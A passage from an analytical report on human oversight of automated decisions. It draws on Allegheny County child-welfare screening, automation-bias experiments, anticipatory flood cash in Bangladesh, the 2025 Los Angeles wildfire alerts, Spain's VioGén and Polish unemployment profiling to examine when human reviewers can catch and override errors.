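De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied reviewers who did have other information. Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the US, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases, which were labelled "mandatory". Because of a technical fault, the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. The researchers later worked out what the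 scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017. Because the study was a retrospective analysis of real decisions, it cannot isolate causes the way an experiment can.

The screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underscored ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have picked the right cases, since social workers offered services to more than half of the underscored families they investigated and to 15% of the other families in that range.

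Scores that were too high caused more trouble. When the tool wrongly displayed the "mandatory" label, screeners still sent 57% of the cases for investigation, overriding the label in the other 43%. They overrode it in 34% of all cases that carried it, so much of their success with wrong labels probably came from a general willingness to override. Some of their overrides of correct labels may also have been justified, since they had to consider more than the score.

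De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did as well as they did because they could hear the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct information. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They had no explanation of the score and didn't know about the fault. This is the best evidence that facts about the case help reviewers detect errors, because the screeners detected them while knowing little about how the system worked or how far to trust a given score.

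This is less encouraging for the cash programme than it may seem, because a wrongful stop resembles a wrongly displayed "mandatory" label, the kind of error the screeners were worse at catching.

The results can go into the formula from the previous section. Someone who rejects a wrong output has both detected the error and acted on it, so the observed rejection rates replace the separate shares for detecting and acting, which together came to 16% in the cash programme. The last column still assumes that 90% of overrides take effect in time.

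| Reviewers | What they could check for themselves | Wrong outputs they did not follow | Wrongful stops corrected at that rate, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammogram | 20% | about 270 |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammogram | 46% | about 610 |
| Child-welfare screeners | Call and county records | 43% | about 580 |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | Scan and medical history | 67% | about 900 |

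Even at the highest rate, about 600 families would wrongly lose their aid. The true figure for an aid agency could be outside this range, because none of these reviewers judged households from a distance using a register.

### Which remedies have held up

Making outputs easy to check against evidence is the remedy with the most consistent support. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output has worked in some settings and failed in others. Explanations and confidence displays are probably the most popular remedies, but they have a poor record of helping reviewers recognize wrong outputs.

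The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

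This may be why explanations sometimes help and often don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the answer less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation such as "low need because of household income" shows how the model reached its result, but it doesn't meet that condition if the reviewer still has to find out whether the household really has that income.

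Explanations can make wrong AI outputs more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described by HealthDay News (2023), clinicians assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Standard AI models improved their accuracy, but systematically biased models reduced it. Suman Pal, a physician not involved in the study, noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that explanations did not significantly limit this damage.

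The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, but in the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. This may be because generative AI gives better explanations than older systems did. But the finding is exploratory, and it concerns average performance, which would also rise if explanations only persuaded people to accept more outputs from a system that is usually right.

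Links to sources are more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the language model listed its sources. A source gives the reader something outside the model to check. In the cash programme, a screen could similarly show where each fact about a household came from and when someone last confirmed it.

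The EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores, but these have had little effect in experiments. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The clinicians reading knee scans saw a confidence level with every AI diagnosis, and the researchers had told them to be careful when it was low. In a middle range of the AI's output, they still did worse with its help than without it.

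Hiding doubtful outputs may work better than labelling them. In a simulation based on the knee scans, withholding the diagnoses most likely to mislead reduced automation bias by an estimated 42%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar approach with hospital data in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. Hiding unreliable predictions improved the combined performance of the model and the clinicians when the model was better than the clinicians, and information about the model's uncertainty helped to choose which predictions to hide. When the clinicians were better, their judgement alone was often at least as fair. Neither simulation shows how busy staff would react to a blank field where they expect a recommendation.

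A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's output, for example by making the reviewer record a judgement before seeing it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier work in which such designs reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did, although people found the most effective ones frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. A first judgement is only as reliable as the information behind it, so a reviewer who has only a register entry to go on has little reason to keep to hers when the model's output differs.

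Training reviewers about AI is sensible but doesn't seem to be enough. The clinicians reading knee scans had seen examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses before they began. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which summarizes a talk on four studies of physicians and language models, describes the benefits of AI training but concludes that physicians remain vulnerable when the model errs.

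Training can direct reviewers' attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they understood the AI to be weak, and they wanted to know more about its strengths and weaknesses. Knowing how a system works is useful for this kind of search, as long as the reviewer can then check the suspicious cases.

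Airports already use planted errors with X-ray screeners, but there is less direct evidence that they work in AI review. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes counting how often people correct deliberately flawed AI suggestions, but as a way to measure their behaviour, not as a proven way to improve it. There is still reason to expect some benefit. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and planted errors would prevent a run like that. They would also give reviewers feedback, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they lacked.

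### Would a less accurate reviewer make things worse?

If a system is already more accurate than its reviewers, letting them overrule it may do harm. The argument has four steps:

1. On cases of this kind, the system is right more often than the reviewer.
2. When the two disagree, the system is therefore more likely to be right.
3. A wrong override does as much harm as an error that the reviewer misses.
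4. Overrides therefore do more harm than good, and the operator should remove the reviewer.

The first premise is often true, and will be true more often as AI improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most participants would have earned more if they had always followed the AI.

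A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve the result if her mistakes fall on different cases from the system's and she has some sense of when to trust herself. The AI that read knee scans was right in 90.9% of readings, and the clinicians working alone were right in 87.2%. But on their own they had correctly read most of the scans that the AI got wrong, and with the AI they reached 96.4%.

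The clinicians needed both of these advantages. The people looking for fake hotel reviews seem to have had neither, and they made the AI's results worse. In experiments where the AI was stronger, people also made its results worse on average, so the objection is right about many existing arrangements. It is strongest where the reviewer has the same data as the model and is worse at interpreting it.

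The model's overall accuracy of 85% also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose that 600 of the 1,500 wrongful stops in the cash programme come from one camp, where clerks entered the family name first and the model therefore matched people with the wrong salary records. A reviewer who used to work in that camp could recognise all 600. She might be worse than the model at judging the other files, but that wouldn't matter if she left the model's decisions on them unchanged.

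The third premise is wrong wherever one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a wrongful stop is *k* times as harmful as a needless payment, an override does more good than harm on average when the probability that the stop is wrong exceeds

1 / (1 + *k*)

If overriding a correct stop does as much harm as leaving a wrongful one in place, the reviewer has to be more than 50% sure that the stop is wrong before she overrides it. If leaving a wrongful stop in place is three times as harmful, she only has to be more than 25% sure. She can therefore be wrong in most of her overrides and still reduce the total harm.

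These points favor a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't over one who only rereads its inputs. They also suggest that a reviewer who overrides the system should be able to name a fact about the case or a known fault in the system. The 2026 meta-analysis offers some support for dividing the work this way. It found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this finding doesn't establish a cause.

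### Reviewing a crisis from a distance

In a crisis, reviewers often lack the independent facts that helped the screeners in Allegheny County. A reviewer in a capital city or at headquarters may never have visited the camp, and may be checking the model's output against the same register the model used.

If the register is out of date, the model and the reviewer will make the same mistake. A family that fled its village in May may still be listed there in June, with a house and two goats. The model recommends a stop, and when the reviewer checks the file, the outdated entry seems to support it. If 900 of the 1,500 wrongful stops came from entries like this, a reviewer with only the register could recognise at most the other 600. More training or a better explanation of the model would not raise that limit. Calling the family or asking someone who works in the area might, but reviewers can't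 do this for 10,000 households in five days, so the agency would have to choose which ones to check.

Maps and forecasts are also hard to check. Agencies now collect less of the data that an analyst would use to check a model, as the earlier figures on WFP's surveys showed. If a model learned from last year's survey, agreement between its hunger forecast and that survey is little evidence that the forecast is right.

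Language is another barrier. Many people in crises speak languages for which little digital text exists, and AI systems tend to perform worse in them. If a model translates an interview and summarises it in English, a reviewer who reads only the English can spot a summary that contradicts itself but not one that is fluent and wrong. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had language models label interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They warn that the models' errors were biased and could lead to misleading conclusions. Collecting more interviews will not solve this, because biased errors don't cancel out as random ones partly do. Newer models probably do better, but an agency would have to test this for the language in question.

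Vinck and Pham found that language models interpret direct statements of need better than needs shaped by fear or stigma. This is especially difficult for reviewers because a missed need can look like a correct result. When a man says "we have no food", his statement is easy to label and check. But a woman who is afraid of the guards at the water point may say only that she prefers to fetch water at noon. A model could file this under water supply, and a reviewer who sees the label and a short summary would find nothing odd. Vinck and Pham want people who know the context to systematically review any analysis that concerns protection, discrimination or safety. To find needs like hers, these reviewers would also have to read interviews in which the model found no protection problem.

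### Losing the skill to check

Detection also depends on skills that reviewers may lose once the AI does most of the work. The screeners in Allegheny County had learned their job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The mammogram experiment gives some reason for concern, because very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones and had presumably gained much of their experience without AI.

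People who learn a task with AI may also learn its mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which participants classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. The AI's bias carried over to their own decisions when they later worked without it. A reviewer who learned the job from a model's recommendations could therefore make the same errors as the model, and asking her to judge each case before seeing the model's recommendation would not prevent them.

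The people who gain most from AI may be the least able to check its outputs. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased outputs greatly reduced the benefit. An agency short of money might replace senior staff with junior staff who use AI. Average performance could hold up for a while, but fewer people at the agency would be able to recognise the model's errors.

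Reviewers who see only the households that a model has flagged also gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary household looks like, which makes errors harder to notice. One precaution is to have them decide some files without any recommendation, including files that the model didn't flag. In the cash programme, each reviewer could decide 20 such files in every round. This would keep them in practice and let the agency compare their decisions with the model's. It is unclear how much practice is enough, because skills may fade over years and none of the experiments described here tracked how well people could work unaided after years of using AI.

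## Time to check, and decisions fixed in advance

A reviewer with good judgement and access to the facts still needs time to use them. The ten reviewers in the invented cash programme work seven hours a day for five days. That gives them 350 hours for 10,000 recommendations, or 126 seconds each. In that time a reviewer can open a file and read why the model recommends a stop, but she can't find out whether the father still has his job.

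To find that out, she has to phone the family and follow up on what they tell her, which takes about 30 minutes. At that pace the team can check 700 households in the five days. Checking all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or a little over 14 weeks for the same ten people. Doing it in one week would take 143 people.

The 126 seconds result from choices the agency made. It assigned ten reviewers, gave them until the next payment date, and ran the model on the whole register at once. It could have run the model on part of the register each week, or had it flag fewer households. If a manager says reviewers have no time for phone calls, the agency can still change the plan to give them more time.

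### Which households to call

Suppose the agency keeps its ten reviewers and its five days. If the reviewers phone 700 households chosen at random, about 15% of the calls, or 105, will involve wrongful stops. If they instead rank the list and start with the recommendations most likely to be wrong, and this raises the share of errors among the 700 to 45%, they will find 315.

| How the reviewers spend 350 hours | Wrongful stops overridden | Wrongful stops left in place |
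|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on each of 10,000 files | 240 | 1,260 |
| Phone calls to 700 households chosen at random | 105 | 1,395 |
| Phone calls to the 700 highest-ranked households | 315 | 1,185 |

The first row uses the detection rate assumed earlier for the hurried review. The other two assume that a call always settles the question and that reviewers act on the answer. Random calls catch fewer errors than the hurried review because they reach so few families. Calls catch more errors than the hurried review only if the ranking raises the share of errors among the families called above about 34% (240 out of 700). A reviewer who has spoken to the family is also less likely to override a correct stop.

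A useful ranking needs some clue to where the errors are, such as register entries that nobody has updated for six months. Ranking by the model's own confidence, which is already on the screen, would put households about which the model is confident and wrong at the bottom of the list, where nobody calls them. The agency could set aside 100 of the 700 calls for households picked at random from the rest. It would find about 32 fewer wrongful stops that week, but might discover a kind of error that the ranking misses.

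The agency should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a family with a baby and no other income has a 20% chance of being wrongly cut off, and a family that owns a shop has a 45% chance. If the mistake would do three times as much harm to the first family, its expected harm is greater (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.45), and that family may deserve the first call.

### The households nobody reaches

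After the ranked calls, 9,300 recommendations remain, of which 1,185 are wrong. With a switch, stops take effect by default, so these 1,185 families lose their aid. With a gate, they keep it, but so do 8,115 families that no longer qualify. Holding back the remaining stops therefore does less harm than carrying them out if one wrongful stop is more than about 6.8 times as harmful as one needless payment. That threshold rises as the ranking improves, because fewer of the unchecked recommendations are then wrong.

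The agency could also announce the stops now and let them take effect a month later. In four weeks the reviewers could phone 2,800 households, and families who received the notice could call the agency first. The delay would cost one more payment to each household that no longer qualifies, money that might have fed families on a waiting list.

Delaying a decision is safe only if the situation is tolerable in the meantime. A family keeps receiving money if an agency postpones stopping its payments, but a fire keeps moving while the fire service postpones an evacuation order. The common advice to take more time over irreversible decisions is incomplete, because doing nothing can be irreversible too. In a rescue, the operator has to find a check that takes seconds or do the checking beforehand.

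### Los Angeles, January 2025

During wildfires that killed more than 30 people, Los Angeles County sent one evacuation warning to far too many people and some evacuation orders too late. No AI model chose whom to warn, but county staff relied on a provider's software to carry out urgent decisions. Their experience shows what extra time for checking can and can't achieve.

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, staff sent a warning about the Kenneth Fire to mobile phones. They meant it for part of the San Fernando Valley and had coded the area correctly, according to Insurance Journal's *LA County Wildfire Alert Mistakenly Sent to Millions Due to Tech Glitch* (2025). It went to nearly 10 million people. In *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the congressman's office blamed software from the county's provider, Genasys. The outline of the area never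 reached the federal channel that carries alerts to phones, probably because of a network disruption, and the software didn't warn staff that the outline was missing.

More time to review the message would probably not have helped. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of no obvious sign of a problem on the screen while staff drafted and sent the message. Staff needed a check on what the system was about to send, after the last point at which an error could occur. Genasys has since added a prompt that warns users when an alert will go to the whole county. The prompt takes a moment to read, but because Genasys could not reproduce the error, nobody can be sure that the prompt would catch it if it recurred. The state sent the county's alerts through its own system until 30 January, while Genasys tested the changes.

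Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. A false alarm is easier to undo than a missed warning, although it frightens people and may make them less likely to believe the next warning. The US communications regulator has given mobile providers until December 2026 to add links to maps showing the recipient's location relative to the emergency. Recipients could then check whether a warning applies to them.

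Thousands of residents in west Altadena received no evacuation order until hours after the first reports of flames there. The official review, McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), leaves open why, as ABC7's *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'* points out. The review found no single point of failure in Los Angeles County's response. County policies contradicted each other on who could decide on warnings and orders. The emergency management office had only 37 full-time employees, the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies, and outdated technology kept departments from sharing what they knew. The county's summary of the findings adds that wind grounded surveillance aircraft almost as soon as the Eaton Fire started, which made it hard to tell people where the fire was.

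Each alert also passed through several people. Commanders in the field decided that an area needed an alert and told a county representative at the command post. The representative relayed the request to the alert unit at the emergency operations centre, which wrote and sent the message. Software had already shortened this process, in which staff used to draw each area by hand and move files between systems. Genasys complained that the congressional investigation had ignored how much its products had sped up evacuation notices.

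The new prompt is a better response to the false alarm than requiring a second signature on every alert, because it interrupts only the rare alert that is about to go to everyone. A second signature would have added a step to the county's alert process, which had already been too slow for west Altadena.

### Aid released by a forecast

Agencies can also avoid delay by making the decision before the emergency. In *anticipatory action*, they agree which forecast will release aid, how much money each will receive and what they will do with it. When the forecast crosses the agreed threshold, the money goes out without a further decision. Otherwise, discussions about whether a forecast is bad enough can use up the few days in which help would still be early. In Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached households 100 days after the severe floods peaked.

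This is the hardest case for the idea of human oversight, because the agencies deliberately remove the person who might notice that today's forecast is wrong. The plan for a 2020 pilot along Bangladesh's Jamuna river, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), sets out the procedure:

1. Before the floods, UN agencies write their project proposals and CERF approves them. It sets aside $5.34 million, including $4.25 million for cash payments through WFP.
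2. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent logs the forecasts for one gauging station, Bahadurabad, twice a day.
3. The *readiness trigger* uses a forecast for ten days ahead. It requires a chance of more than 50% that the river's flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, a level it reaches about once in five years. CERF then sends the approval letters, and the agencies choose households and prepare to pay them.
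4. The *activation trigger* uses a forecast for five days ahead. It requires the water to rise more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. WFP then sends each chosen household 4,500 taka, about $53.
5. If the activation trigger isn't reached by the end of October, the agencies return what they haven't spent.

In 2020 the river reached the readiness trigger on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that WFP paid 23,434 households, more than half of them on 14 July. On average, the money arrived seven days before the water peaked where each household lived.

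The two stages also create time for checking. From 4 July, WFP staff phoned the households on its lists and reached 38,000 of them. They confirmed each person's name, home area and mobile wallet number, which takes far less time than finding out whether a family still qualifies for aid. An agency can make that many calls before a flood only if it starts them on the basis of an early and uncertain forecast.

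### Later versions of the trigger

The agencies used the river plan again in July 2024. CERF released $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert, according to Alhassan, and the agencies and their partners reached about 430,000 people within five days. Protests and curfews were disrupting movement in Bangladesh at the time, and UN Bangladesh (2026) notes that further help was hard to organise, which made the early aid more valuable.

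The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, then revised the plan. Its *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) describes the new version as based on lessons from both activations. The readiness trigger now requires a flow that the river reaches about once in ten years, according to *From Inception to Impact* (2025), a presentation on the programme's first decade. The activation trigger is still 0.85 metres above the danger level.

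Flash floods leave much less time. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation* (2026) describes a case in north-eastern Bangladesh, where forecasts on 28 April 2026 indicated that a river would rise more than a metre above the monsoon danger level two days later. WFP activated its plan on 29 April and began sending warnings and cash within hours. It spent about $1.28 million and supported 122,290 people with cash. Because flash floods are hard to predict, WFP and a technical partner had checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels to reduce the risk of a false alarm. Several other organisations acted on a different trigger, from a draft national protocol, which the river reached only after water had covered crop fields.

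### What early cash achieved

Pople and colleagues compared families who received the 2020 payment with families on the same lists who did not, mostly because they lacked a working account with the mobile payment company WFP used. Ten to 12 weeks later, children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults rated their lives 18.7% higher. Paid families had also been more likely to move people and animals to safety. WFP did not assign the payments at random, and the paid group was slightly better educated, so differences other than the payment may explain part of these results.

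*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a trial that randomly assigned villages to receive the same sum early or late. The trial covered 300 villages in Bangladesh in 2024 and 138 in Nepal in 2022. In Bangladesh, the early group received its money two days before the flood peaked and the main comparison group about a month after the peak. Before the later payments, households in the early groups scored 2.4% higher on an index of food consumption and reported less depression. Early payment therefore helped families when they were worst off, and the groups did about equally well once both had received their money.

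These gains are modest, and we can't judge from them whether the trigger was a good one. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so their trial could not measure how much aid goes to the wrong places when a forecast is inaccurate. The trial supports paying early once a severe flood is on its way, but the case for paying automatically also depends on a reliable trigger.

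### Overseeing a rule

If nobody reviews the individual decision, people can still set, test and revise the rule, and have a limited power to stop it. A rule that acts on a 50% chance of a severe flood will sometimes send agencies into preparation for a flood that never comes, without anyone having made a mistake. The rule itself is wrong if a different threshold would have served people better over many floods.

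The people who set the rule have to decide how severe a flood must be, how much warning the agencies need and how likely the flood must be before the agencies act. Forecasters can supply the probabilities, but they can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each flood that the agencies act on in time. The planners of the 2020 pilot decided to count a flood as severe if it affected more than 40% of the population or damaged 20% of household assets.

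Testing the rule means applying it to past years and counting how often it would have failed. The 2020 plan reports such an analysis. In 40% of past cases, the readiness trigger was met and the activation trigger followed. In 30%, only the readiness trigger was met, and in the remaining 30%, the activation trigger was met without earlier warning. So three in seven readiness alerts would have led to no payment, and three in seven activations would have come before the agencies were ready. In those activations, the Red Crescent could not have paid its share of the families, because it needed the ten days to select them.

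Revising the rule involves similar trade-offs. The stricter readiness trigger should reduce needless preparations. But since the activation trigger is unchanged, more activations will probably come without a ten-day warning. Whether this is an improvement depends on how quickly the agencies can now pay without that warning. They have registered 500,000 households in advance to speed up payments.

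The 2020 plan leaves little room for anyone to intervene once the forecast has crossed the threshold. The Resident Coordinator, the UN's most senior official in the country, "may call for a meeting", but the agencies can start work without waiting for it, and there is no time to change the projects. A stronger power to stop payments would be useful if it were narrow. For example, an official could have six hours to halt them because a gauge is broken or a data feed has failed. If she did nothing, the money would go out. Requiring her approval would bring back the delay that the rule is meant to avoid.

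An automatic payment is also easier to justify than an automatic stop. If the flood doesn't come, a poor family has received $53 that might have helped someone else more, which does far less harm than a wrongful stop. So the success of automatic payments doesn't justify automatic stops.

The forecasts in the 2020 pilot came from weather and river models. Spencer (2024), in *Humanitarian AI revisited*, sees anticipatory action as a promising use of AI prediction but warns of algorithmic failure. An operator that switched to an AI forecast would have to retest the trigger, and do so again whenever the provider updated the model. A new version's forecasts could cross the same threshold more or less often, which would change the rule in practice without any change to its wording.

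### When a rule fails everywhere at once

A bad rule can fail everyone it covers at once. Suppose a severe flood threatens 10,000 households and the trigger has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. On average, 1,000 households go without help, the same as if officials decided case by case and wrongly turned away one household in ten. But the officials' mistakes would leave out about 1,000 households in every flood, while the rule would leave out either nobody or all 10,000. All-or-nothing failure is probably worse, because families in a village where nobody received money can't borrow from a neighbour who did.

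The 2020 pilot had a smaller failure of this kind. To save time, WFP contracted only one of 16 mobile payment companies, bKash, and could pay only people with an active and correctly reported bKash account. More than 14,000 of the households it had reached by phone received nothing. They lived in the same villages as the families who were paid, and nearly all households surveyed had access to some kind of mobile wallet. This planning decision excluded people throughout the area, and the staff making the calls could not correct it for individual families.

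A trigger also cannot respond to anything outside its data. CNA's *Floods, landslides kill 44 in Bangladesh, leave over 1 million stranded* (2026) reports that floods and landslides killed at least 44 people in south-eastern Bangladesh in July 2026. A gauge on the Jamuna, in the north, could not have given warning of them. WFP had a separate programme that supported about 75,000 people in the south-east, according to BSS's *WFP activates pre-flood assistance in CHT vulnerable areas* (2026), but flooding had already begun in the region when WFP announced the payments.

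The objection is a good reason not to rely on one rule. Bangladesh had 24 active plans for eight kinds of hazard in May 2026, with $37.5 million set aside, according to the Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026). Plans with different triggers are less likely to fail together. According to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025), the Red Crescent's flood protocol was triggered on 9 July 2024. The UN's had been triggered five days earlier. Agencies also need money for ordinary relief when every trigger misses a flood, and the 2020 plan allowed for this.

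The objection is weaker as an argument for returning to case-by-case decisions. A mistake that affects everyone in the same way is easier to find by testing on past floods than thousands of separate misjudgements, and one correction removes it. But someone has to make that correction before the next flood. IFRC documents show that the Bangladesh Red Crescent asked to keep its existing flood protocol until 31 October 2026 because work on new thresholds and the technical review by the national forecasting agencies were taking longer than planned. The request covered the whole 2026 monsoon season and left the early actions unchanged.

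## Authority to refuse, and blame without authority

In the invented cash programme, the reviewers recognise 300 wrongful stops but prevent only 216. They let 60 stand because they are unsure whether they are right or whether their manager would back them, and they override another 24 too late for the payment platform. More evidence and time could settle some of their doubts, but the other failures come from a lack of authority.

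A reviewer has the *authority to override* if the rules permit it, the procedure is workable, she won't lose her job or standing over an honest mistake, and the next system or office acts on her decision. Any of these can be missing even when an agency's manual gives a human the final decision.

### More than an override button

Officials may have permission to overrule a system only in some ways or for some reasons. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers fill in a questionnaire and the system assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. The Ministerio del Interior's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), allow officers to raise this level but not to lower it. They may raise it because of signs that the questionnaire doesn't cover, such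 as something the man said when they arrested him. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to an answer already on the form has no clear permission to raise the level for that reason.

The ban on lowering the level is sensible because it protects a woman from an officer who doesn't believe her. Too little protection can lead to her death, which is worse than spending police time on protection she didn't need. The cash programme could follow the same principle by letting one reviewer keep a household's aid going but requiring two to end it.

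Even when overrides are allowed, they can be too much work. Suppose the agency's override form takes 20 minutes, while accepting a recommendation takes one click. The 240 justified overrides would then take 80 of the team's 350 hours. In Poland, advisers at employment offices had to justify their decision only if they departed from the algorithm's recommendation. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a guide for aid workers, warns that people won't override a system if doing so feels "risky, bureaucratic, or discouraged". It also advises agencies to document every override. Both pieces of advice are sound, but an agency that documents only overrides makes overriding more work than accepting. It could ask for one line of explanation for each override and for each of a random sample of acceptances.

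Penalties for overrides are often informal. A team leader who asks every Friday why one reviewer has twice as many overrides as her colleagues may only be curious, but a reviewer on a three-month contract will probably accept more recommendations the following week.

Finally, an override has to last. A reviewer may restore a family's payment in June while the register still lists the father's old salary. The model then flags the family again in July, and a different reviewer accepts the recommendation. To prevent this, someone has to correct the register, or the system has to store the first reviewer's decision and her reason.

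The next office also needs the means to act. Each VioGén risk level comes with mandatory protection measures, but the officer who assesses the risk may not command enough people to carry them out. The Spanish rules then require the officer to inform whoever can assign the staff and to record the problem in the system. The record doesn't protect the woman in the meantime, but it later shows who knew that protection was missing.

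Judges and prosecutors also receive VioGén's result, in a report the system generates. The rules require this report to list the answers and the resulting risk level, but not an officer's reasons for raising the level, although these may appear elsewhere in the police file. The Basque police use a different tool, and AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes how judges there have to weigh its result against their own opinion in every case. If an officer accepts a score without checking it, a judge may therefore mistake it for an independent police assessment.

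### How often officials depart from the system

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) attributes it to the external audit mentioned earlier and concludes that human oversight has become a formality. But the audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took the figure from a 2014 study because the ministry never gave Eticas access to the data. Eticas describes it in one place as a share of cases and in another as a share of officers, which could differ if a few officers make most of the changes. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spanish officials also put the acceptance rate at about 95%. They may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one.

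Officers could only raise the score, so the remaining 5% were all increases. Some other women probably needed an increase and didn't get one. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed, and found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women (56%) as negligible or low risk, the levels that called for the least protection. About 87% of all active cases in 2021 were at those levels, so the scores do seem to contain some information about danger.

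Officers may hesitate to raise a score because the police lack the staff to act on it. *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025) lists 104,770 active cases at the end of October 2025, of which 89,006 were low risk and 1,011 were high or extreme. Moving 1% of the low-risk cases to high would nearly double the number of cases in the top two levels. The designers of an earlier version of the system had partly set the boundaries between levels to match the resources available.

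Spain announced an overhaul in January 2025 after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness, as The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). VioGén 2 took effect on 30 June 2025. It has no "unappreciated" risk level, the lowest in the old system, so every woman with an active case is now rated at least low risk. The ministry's statistics count cases by level but don't show how often officers change a level, so it is unclear whether the 95% figure, which describes the old system, holds for the new one.

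In Poland, advisers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. Some advisers also altered the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, but the 4% figure excludes these cases because the software recorded them as agreement. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, gave advisers 22 answers to choose from. Entering a false answer may help one person, but it also hides the algorithm's mistake from anyone who could correct it.

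The low rate did not mean that staff trusted the system, either. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how frontline staff oversaw the algorithm. A better override button would have changed only the technology. The government abandoned profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the system's use of personal data lacked a proper basis in statute.

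Two cases from the section on detecting errors can be set beside these figures:

| System | Decisions counted | Share that departed | What counted as a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, in a 2014 study | Police risk assessments | about 5% | An officer raised the score |
| Polish profiling, 2014–2019 | Profiles of unemployed people | under 4% | An adviser changed the profile |
| Child-welfare tool, Allegheny County | Cases labelled "mandatory" | 34% | Staff did not investigate |
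| Cardiac arrest alerts, Copenhagen | 318 arrests correctly flagged on screen | 7% | The dispatcher did not recognise the arrest |

The rates aren't directly comparable. The Copenhagen figure covers only correct alerts, and a dispatcher who misses a cardiac arrest hasn't necessarily decided to reject the alert. The Allegheny figure covers only the cases with the highest scores. The Allegheny figure is still striking because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the label. Needing approval may also have made refusing safer for screeners, since they would not have made a wrong decision alone.

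### Why accepting can be safer than refusing

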